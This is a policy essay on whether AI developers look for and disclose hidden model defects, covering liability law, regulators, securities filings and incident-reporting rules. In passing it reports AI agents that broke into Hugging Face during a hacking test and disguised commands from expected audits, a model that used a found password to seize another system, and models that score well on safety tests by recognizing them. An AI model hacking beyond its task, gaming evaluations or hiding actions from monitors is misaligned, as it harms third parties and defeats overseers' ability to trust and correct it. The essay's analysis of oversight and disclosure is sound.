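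OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The employees' fears concern future decisions, so they aren't evidence that either company has released a model it knew to be unsafe. But they do suggest that some flaws can't yet be repaired, which leaves forgoing the release as the only safe choice. A developer in that position has the most to lose from disclosure, but it also has many worried employees who could talk, so it is more likely to get caught if it stays silent.

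### The case for finding flaws early

Finding and fixing flaws early can save a developer money. If finding the flaw early cuts the repair cost in the example from 30 to 8, repairing it is better than staying silent even when the chance of discovery is only 0.1.

OpenAI's own investigation supports this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. OpenAI designed the new monitoring after it knew what had gone wrong, so the monitoring estimate is probably too favorable. Even so, stopping one evaluation in June would have been far less disruptive than losing two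 weeks of training.

Repair can also make a model better at its job. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed and kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test would grade them, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores. A model that reports an impossible task and stops would have saved OpenAI a lot of computing power. Customers would presumably also prefer such a model.

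Small errors can also be a sign of larger ones. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier, smaller leak of Opus 4.6's reasoning into its training rewards. Doing so might have prevented the larger leak that affected three models.

These savings depend on the flaw eventually hurting the developer. Models that break out of their test environments cause trouble for the company that trains them, but a hiring model that marks down women may never cause its developer any trouble. Repairing it early would save the developer nothing unless customers asked about the bias or a court made someone pay for it.

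## How liability law treats a developer that knew

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who were never its customers, such as a patient whose X-ray was misread by the developer's software. The amount can depend on what the developer knew. A company's lawyers may therefore see an internal finding of a defect as a legal risk in itself and think it safer not to look for one. Under American law, this is true for punitive damages but much less so for ordinary compensation.

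### What knowledge changes

Most American liability law is state law, so the details vary. The most common claim is negligence, or taking too little care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

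*B* < *PL*

Suppose testing a model at more hospitals costs $50,000 and a serious failure would do $10 million of harm. If the chance of failure seems to be 1 in 1,000, the expected harm (*PL*) is $10,000 and the developer can reasonably skip the test. If a probe result raises the chance to 1 in 50, *PL* is $200,000 and skipping the test is negligent.

A developer that never looked can't simply rely on its own low estimate of the risk. Courts ask what a company knew or should have known, and they expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court ruled that manufacturers must keep up with research and test their products.

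Failure to warn works in much the same way. A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knows about or that reasonable testing would reveal, and in many states the duty continues after the sale. With medical products, the warning usually goes to the doctor rather than the patient.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But in design-defect cases, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which brings back much of the negligence test. Hylton (2013) cites the legal scholar Alan Schwartz's objection that courts in such cases assume judges and juries can assess consumers' trade-offs between risk and safety. A jury would face a similar problem in deciding whether a developer should have given up some of a model's accuracy at one hospital to make it work better at others.

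Strict liability also applies only to products. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic told investors that the law has not yet settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much the company owes.

The mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the company's chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge also let the mother pursue a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI, which would have required proof of what Google knew. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google knew.

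A developer's knowledge of a defect matters most for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. California, for example, allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must also have been involved. A junior researcher's note about the defect might not be enough unless a manager had read it.

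Punitive damages can be much larger than the compensation. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court said this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that canceled an audit because a researcher had warned that it would find bias might meet that standard, though one that simply never hired interpretability researchers probably would not.

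### How an internal finding reaches a court

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. This process, called discovery, covers chat messages, lab notebooks and test results as well as formal reports. Lawyers can also question the researchers under oath. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company.

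A judge can dismiss a claim before discovery if it isn't plausible on the facts the victim already has, and the victim of a hidden defect may have very few. Even if the finding emerges in discovery, a court order may keep it confidential, and most cases settle before trial. Discovery can therefore cost a developer a lot of money without its other customers learning about the defect.

Companies can withhold some documents by claiming legal privilege. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege covers the communication, not the facts in it. A researcher who told a lawyer that a model relied on a shortcut would still have to answer questions about the shortcut. Copying a lawyer on a routine test report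 doesn't make the report privileged.

Privilege also fails if a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia applied this exception to Meta in a dispute over its lawyers' advice to researchers on how to handle findings about harm to teenagers.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes a developer's knowledge less important. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer has to compensate people for injury, property damage or lost personal data caused by a defect, even if it was careful. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't use its own failure to look as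 a defense. Every published interpretability method could therefore weaken this defense for all developers.

The directive also helps victims get evidence. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant material and to present it in a form that is easy to understand, which would help when the evidence is raw activations. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

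EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret national law in line with it as far as possible. The directive doesn't cover discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would need to sue under another law.

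### One note and three developers

A hypothetical company sells software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. In March one of its researchers writes in an internal note that the model relies partly on whether the image came from a portable scanner, which hospitals use for patients too ill to walk. The model has ranked every image in the company's tests correctly. In October a woman with pneumonia walks into a hospital and has her X-ray taken on a fixed scanner. The software ranks it as routine, a doctor reads it two days late, and she suffers permanent lung damage.

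She sues the developer in an American court. At first she knows only that the software ranked her X-ray too low. Her lawyer asks for all records on how the model ranks X-rays and finds the March note.

Even with the note, she has to prove that the shortcut caused this mistake. Her expert could run the same X-ray through the same version of the model after changing only the signs of which scanner took it. If the ranking changes to urgent, she has good evidence that the shortcut was the cause. If it doesn't, the model may have missed her pneumonia for another reason. She also has to show that an urgent ranking would have led to earlier treatment and less damage. The developer's correct test results support its argument that the product was reasonably safe, but they don't disprove either point.

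Assuming she can prove causation, her prospects depend on what the developer did before October:

| Claim | It warned the hospital in March | It knew and stayed silent | It never looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Weaker, but possible if a repair was cheap | Strong | Depends on whether a reasonable developer would have looked |
| Failure to warn | Weak if the warning was clear | Strong | Depends on whether reasonable testing would have found the shortcut |
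| Defective design | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | Possible if managers knew | Unlikely unless it avoided looking on purpose |

The developer that warned the hospital is in the best position. If it recommended that a radiologist check low-ranked images from fixed scanners and the hospital ignored the advice, much of the blame moves to the hospital. But a warning doesn't excuse every bad design. If balancing the training data would have removed the shortcut at little cost, the patient can argue that the developer should have done that.

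The note proves that the silent developer could have given the same warning. The developer might reply that the finding was preliminary, but a jury would then want to know why nobody tried the obvious test of comparing images from the two kinds of scanner.

A developer that never looked for defects has an easier time with the jury, but it doesn't necessarily have a good defense. In 2018, Zech and colleagues described X-ray models that relied on cues about which hospital an image came from, and in 2020 DeGrave and colleagues found more shortcuts. An expert could testify that by 2026 any competent maker of X-ray software should have tested for this kind of problem. It would be much harder to argue that every developer should have examined its model's activations, since few do so in depth.

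Even a common practice can be negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned their crews about. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

### When ignorance is cheaper

In the running example, reporting a hidden defect costs a developer 20, and getting caught hiding it costs 100. Victims can still sue if outsiders find the defect but no evidence that the developer knew about it, so suppose that outcome costs the developer 40. As before, outsiders have a 0.4 chance of finding the defect and, if they do, a 0.3 chance of finding evidence that the developer knew. Assume that a developer that reports the defect faces no further claims.

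If the model has the flaw, the developer's average loss is:

- 20 if it looked and reported the flaw
- 0.12 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 = 23.2 if it looked and stayed silent
- 0.4 × 40 = 16 if it never looked

The earlier calculation, in which silence cost only 12, left out liability for the flaw itself. When that liability is included, a developer pays less if it reports the flaw than if it stays silent, but it pays least if it never looks for flaws.

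A duty to investigate can change this by raising the 40. Call the new figure *N*. Let *c* be the cost of looking and *d* the chance that the flaw exists. A developer that looks, and reports any flaw it finds, loses 20*d* + *c* on average. One that doesn't look loses 0.4*Nd*. Looking is cheaper when

*N* > 50 + 2.5*c*/*d*

If looking costs 1 and the chance of a flaw is 0.3, a developer will look only if *N* is above about 58. If the chance is 0.02, *N* has to be above 175, which is more than a developer that knew would pay. So if courts treated ignorance exactly like knowledge and set *N* at 100, developers would look for flaws with at least a 5 percent chance of existing, but not for less likely ones. That may be sensible, since reasonable care doesn't require an expensive search for every remote possibility.

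A duty to investigate gives developers much less reason to look for flaws that outsiders rarely find. If outsiders would find the flaw only one time in ten, never looking costs 10 on average even when *N* is 100, while reporting still costs 20. Courts can't remove that advantage for most hidden defects unless something else, such as an inspection, makes discovery more likely.

A cheap repair can close the gap without any duty. If fixing the flaw early costs the developer 8, looking for it pays as long as *c* is below 8*d*, even when *N* is 40.

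### What liability does to disclosure before a sale

These calculations treat the price as fixed, but liability can also change what buyers learn from the price. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2006) studied a monopolist that knows whether its product is safe. The monopolist can pay to prove this to buyers, or say nothing and let them judge the product's safety from its price.

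Let *θ* be the chance that the product does no harm. A safer product costs more to make, at *kθ* per unit. If the product does harm, the firm pays *γ* and the customer bears the rest of the loss. The firm's full cost per unit is therefore

*kθ* + (1 − *θ*)*γ*

Suppose *k* is 10, so a product that does no harm 90 percent of the time costs 9 to make and one that does no harm 50 percent of the time costs 5. If the firm pays 4 for each injury, the total cost per unit is 9.4 for the safer product and 7 for the less safe one. If it pays 30, the totals are 12 and 20, so high enough liability makes the safer product cheaper.

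When liability is light, the safe firm can signal safety with a high price. The less safe firm won't copy it, because it earns more on each sale and so loses more when a high price drives customers away. But the high price also means fewer people buy the safe product. The firm ignores the part of that loss that customers bear, so it sometimes signals with its price when proving safety would be better for society. In those cases, a duty to disclose may help.

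When liability is heavy, the safe firm typically signals its safety with a low price instead, which the less safe firm can't afford to match. More people then buy the safe product. Daughety and Reinganum find that disclosure does harm here even if it is free, because it would let the safe firm raise its price again. The less safe firm never pays to disclose in either case, because buyers can already tell from its price that its product is less safe.

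The price of an AI model is unlikely to reveal much about its safety. Running a biased model costs about as much as running a fair one, and hidden defects produce few liability claims, so both kinds of model have similar full costs. Daughety and Reinganum note that price can't signal safety when these costs are equal. They also assume that the firm knows how safe its product is, and Klement and Neeman point out in a comment on the paper that the firm can't choose or control that safety. The paper's analysis therefore can't show whether liability would lead a developer to look for a flaw or repair one.

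### What the FTC can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it, and companies need evidence for factual claims about their products before they make them. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias without evidence. A developer therefore has a duty to check for bias before claiming its product has none, but it can avoid that duty by saying nothing about bias.

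In 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported at the end of September that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents the public hadn't known about. In October the FTC sent each company about 50 pages of demands for documents. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them.

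If an interpretability finding concerned a safeguard or contradicted the company's marketing, such demands could turn it up even though no victim would know to ask for it. They raise the chance that a silent developer gets caught, but they can't uncover records of a test that nobody ran. Curi reports that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

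### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives companies another reason to disclose. A company selling new shares is liable to buyers if its registration statement is false or misleading in a way that matters to investors, even if the company didn't know. Ignorance offers less protection than it does in a negligence case. But some required disclosures cover only trends and uncertainties that management knows about, so a company that hasn't looked for defects has less to report.

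Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. One warning is that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

The filing also addresses hidden defects fairly directly. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also said its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. These admissions are useful, but a hospital or an employer can't learn from them what is wrong with the version it uses.

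General warnings also protect a company legally, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk when it has warned of almost everything. The exception is when it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, which got Google's parent company, Alphabet, into trouble. In 2018 Google found a bug in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

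Anthropic did describe some specific failures. In one, according to Almazora, an early version of a model was working on an impossible test when it found a stored password, which it used to take control of another organization's system and view one person's personal data. Anthropic also updated the filing as its position changed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warned in the November 2 amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met that threshold.

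Critics still found the filing too reassuring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that it treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and plays down the danger. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that it has little about risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus for the public. Securities law isn't designed to provide one. Investors put $81.3 billion into the company in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a bias that harms thousands of job applicants may be too small to matter to them.

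Some harms may be too large for liability to cover. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI accident. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance allow, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst harms.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on the cover. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a patient harmed by a hidden defect can't sue on that ground.

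## What reporting rules require now, and which designs would change the incentive

People can sue only after a defect has harmed someone, but a legislature can make developers report it before then. The main rules for the most advanced AI models, in the European Union, California and New York, mostly require incident reports after serious harm, so a developer that finds a hidden defect will rarely have to file one.

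### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers must report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines. Developers that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

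The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, finalized by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes most of its definitions from SB 53.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
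| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident", which means one of three kinds of actual harm or certain kinds of deception by a model | Same as California |
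| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or for 24-hour reports a suitable authority |
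| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblowers | EU law protects workers who report breaches of the Act | Protects staff who work on the risk of such incidents | No protection in the act itself |

Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days to report a death. According to The Next Web, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm.

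California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting as soon as they know enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's wording makes it harder for developers to delay reporting by never concluding that an incident occurred, as carmakers can with defects.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company California can fine. The maximum European fine is at least 15 times as large.

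California's whistleblower rule protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the response. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protections and outside audits, but the final version has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report illegal conduct.

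California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests. Both will publish anonymized totals every year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Customers may therefore learn that an incident happened without learning whose model was involved.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other ways the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override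 conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Courts haven't settled the question. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

Congress could override state laws, including SB 53. A bipartisan draft would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11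 bills had reached the House floor.

In November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, when bills from the current Congress expire and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would widen the definition of an incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas the state laws require a death or injury. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license outside verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

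### A model that does well because it recognizes tests

Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model that scored well on safety tests. Its researchers weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, and the model misbehaves more often. The good scores therefore depend partly on the model recognizing tests. Nobody has been harmed. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

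In Europe the developer doesn't have to file an incident report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, and the defect hasn't led to any.

California's definition has four parts. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is about deception and doesn't require harm, but it sets several conditions:

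- The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". A model that behaves well only to get through a test may be doing this. It may also just be more cautious with prompts that look artificial, and the steering experiment can't distinguish the two.
- The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The developer could argue that everything happened during tests. But a test of whether a model will help to build a weapon isn't designed to elicit deception, so this exception may not apply.
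- It must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The last condition probably rules out a report, because the finding shows that the developer has less evidence of safety than it thought, not that the risk of a catastrophe has increased. California would require one only if the experiment also revealed something much worse, such as that the model would help with a biological weapon outside the tests. New York's law uses the same wording, so this will be true there from January. The FRONTIER Act would keep these conditions too.

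The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes much closer to meeting the definition. Hochberg recounts that the agents disguised some commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined, because they wrongly expected an audit. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the agents attacked a real company. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, so a lawyer could argue that the agents hadn't subverted its monitoring.

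Other duties may still apply to the finding about test recognition. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". A developer could break this rule by presenting its scores as evidence that the model won't escape its control, without disclosing that the scores depend on the model recognizing tests. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that had never checked for test recognition could use this exemption more easily than one that had the finding on file, so even the ban on misleading statements gives developers some reason not to check.

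Europe's code requires developers to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, and the finding probably belongs there. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the code and California's law. The framework commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such a condition would arise when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, or is in ordinary use.

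OpenAI's framework puts a model that can tell it is in a test "if prompted" in the lowest of three tiers for loss of control. The middle tier is for models that can reliably evade many methods of detection. A model that recognizes tests without prompting, and doesn't mention it, fits neither tier well, so people can disagree about how serious that behavior is. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

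If staff already use the model inside the company, SB 53 also requires the developer to summarize, normally every three months, "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. It proposes a list that includes results on evaluation awareness and on how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. If a rule required these disclosures, the developer would have to report the finding without first deciding whether it was an incident.

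The state laws would never require an incident report for a hiring model that marks down women, because the harm isn't a catastrophe. European rules could require one if the bias led to a breach of EU discrimination law, but by then the model would already have rejected applicants. None of these rules for general-purpose models covers X-ray software, which medical device regulators handle instead.

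### Why a fine for silence isn't enough

The running example can now include the choice of whether to look. Suppose half of all models have the defect, and looking for it also helps the developer debug its model, which is worth 4 after the cost of looking. Outsiders discover an existing defect one time in ten and always find out whether the developer knew. As before, reporting a defect costs 20, getting caught hiding one costs 100, and a defect that the developer didn't know about costs 40 if it comes out. The average costs are:

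- Look and stay silent: 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 1
- Don't look: 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2
- Look and disclose: 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6

With no reporting rule, the developer looks for defects and doesn't report what it finds. Suppose the law adds a fine for hiding a defect. The developer pays it only if the defect exists and comes to light, so a fine of 120 adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 120 = 6 to the average cost of silence, bringing it to 7. The developer will then stop looking, which still costs 2, rather than switch to disclosure. Raising the fine further makes no difference, because a developer that doesn't look never pays it.

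A developer does best by disclosing only if the penalty for not looking is more than 4 and the penalty for silence is more than 5. If the penalty for silence is too small, a developer penalized for not looking will look and keep quiet about what it finds.

| Average penalty | Look and stay silent | Don't look | Look and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **1** | 2 | 6 |
| 6 for silence | 7 | **2** | 6 |
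| 5 for not looking | **1** | 7 | 6 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | **6** |

SB 53 resembles the second row because it fines developers for failing to report an incident but doesn't require them to examine their models' internals. A fine for failing to examine them would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a test took place. If inspectors visited one developer in four, a fine of more than 16 would be enough. A fine for failing to report would have to exceed 100, since it depends on outsiders discovering the defect.

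In Hochberg's mathematical model, penalties can lead an AI to hide its cheating, and rewarding it for honestly reporting that a task is impossible can work better, as long as someone checks a share of the reports. For developers, the equivalent of a reward is a lower cost of reporting. In the example, if reporting cost less than 10 instead of 20, disclosure would be the cheapest choice even without penalties.

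### Requiring developers to look

A duty to test would directly address developers' reluctance to look for defects. Its main weakness is that there is no agreed standard for an adequate search. Europe's code already has this problem with risk modeling. It requires developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is. A requirement to use state-of-the-art interpretability methods would leave developers at least as free to choose an easy test.

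The Federation of American Scientists suggests that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release could help, but warns that standard measures may be premature. Under such a rule, customers would no longer have to guess which developers hadn't searched for hidden defects, though the rule wouldn't guarantee that the others had searched well.

Lawmakers could also require a test for one well-defined problem. For example, they could require a developer that publishes a safety score to publish a second score from the same test, run while the model's representation of being tested is weakened. The second score may depend on how the developer weakens that representation, so an evaluator could repeat the test at several strengths and steer with unrelated representations for comparison, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

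### Making a report cost less

Confidential reports to a regulator suit developers that worry about losing sales, getting bad press or helping rivals. In the example, a report costs the developer 20. If more than half of that comes from these harms, confidentiality alone would make disclosure the cheapest choice. Ding's model of competing laboratories also supports a confidential channel, but for warnings about dangerous capabilities rather than hidden defects.

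Charnock and colleagues propose publishing short summaries and giving regulators or trusted outsiders the sensitive details. They acknowledge that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will object to what it reads.

The best objection to confidentiality is that the people at risk may never hear of the defect. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the governor, legislators and other agencies, but SB 53 creates no procedure for warning customers. A hospital or employer would need such a warning to start checking the model's work. A better rule would let the regulator contact affected customers and would make the report public after a fixed period.

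Confidentiality also doesn't stop the government from using a report against the company that filed it. In California, the attorney general can see incident reports and is the official who sues for penalties. New York's new office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. A developer that fears lawsuits and investigations therefore needs a safe harbor, a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report against it in specified ways.

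Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations. Patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain their original medical records.

A similar rule for AI would protect the developer's report to the regulator but not the test results or internal notes behind it. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the injured patient could still get the researcher's March note, so the safe harbor would remove little of the developer's legal risk. If it also covered the note, the patient would lose the best evidence. This is a serious objection, because the law can't give developers much reassurance without weakening victims' cases.

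One compromise would protect a developer from fines and punitive damages if it reports quickly and warns its customers, while victims could still claim ordinary compensation. This would remove the part of liability that depends most on what the developer knew. It wouldn't help with a developer that mainly fears losing customers.

### Reporting near misses

Some findings stay private because nothing bad has happened yet and nobody thinks of them as incidents. OpenAI treated its agents' posts on a German wiki as a research matter, and a developer could easily do the same with the finding that a model does well on tests because it recognizes them. Aviation has a reporting system for problems that haven't yet caused harm.

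In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn those at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots didn't trust it because the FAA also punished them for violations, so NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes lessons from the reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, except over accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

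A similar body for AI could accept reports from any researcher who found signs of a defect inside a model, even if their employer considered the evidence too uncertain to publish. It could then tell other developers to check for the same defect. Because individuals would file the reports, executives who feared bad publicity couldn't block them.

Anonymity works for pilots because there are many of them. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed report about a new tool or an unusual model would often reveal which company it came from. Removing those details could make the report useless to other researchers. Researchers also have less to gain than pilots, who avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake, because a researcher who reports an employer's model wasn't facing one. Researchers mainly need protection from dismissal and confidentiality agreements, which California's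 whistleblower law provides only for reports of catastrophic dangers or violations of the law.

### Time to repair before publication

A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't want to announce a problem it hasn't fixed, or because attackers could exploit the details. Computer security has a common practice for this called coordinated disclosure, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, then publishes it after a delay that gives the company time to fix it. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give other companies 90 days.

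The delay lets a developer publish the repair along with the defect. If an early repair costs 8 and publishing a repaired defect costs 5, as in the earlier examples, looking, repairing and publishing costs 0.5 × 13 − 4 = 2.5 on average. That is more than the 1 for silence but much less than the 6 for disclosing without a repair. The penalties could therefore be smaller, at just over 1.5 for silence and just over 0.5 for not looking.

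In computer security, though, the finder is usually an outsider who will publish whether or not the company is ready. With a hidden defect, the finder is usually the developer itself, so nobody else can enforce the deadline. A private report to a regulator could start the countdown to disclosure. The deadline would have to apply even if no repair worked, because otherwise the worst defects could stay secret indefinitely.

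Hall and colleagues observe that the danger comes from the flaw, not the particular attack that reveals it, so hiding the attack doesn't make the system safe. Similarly, a shortcut in a hiring model affects applicants whether or not anyone has described it.

Coordinated disclosure would work best for open-weight models, because outsiders can examine their internals, and for defects that several developers probably share. Companies could also pay outsiders for finding hidden defects, as many already do for security flaws. Researchers who look for flaws in AI systems would need a safe harbor of their own because, as Hall and colleagues note, companies' unclear and inconsistent policies still expose them to legal risks.

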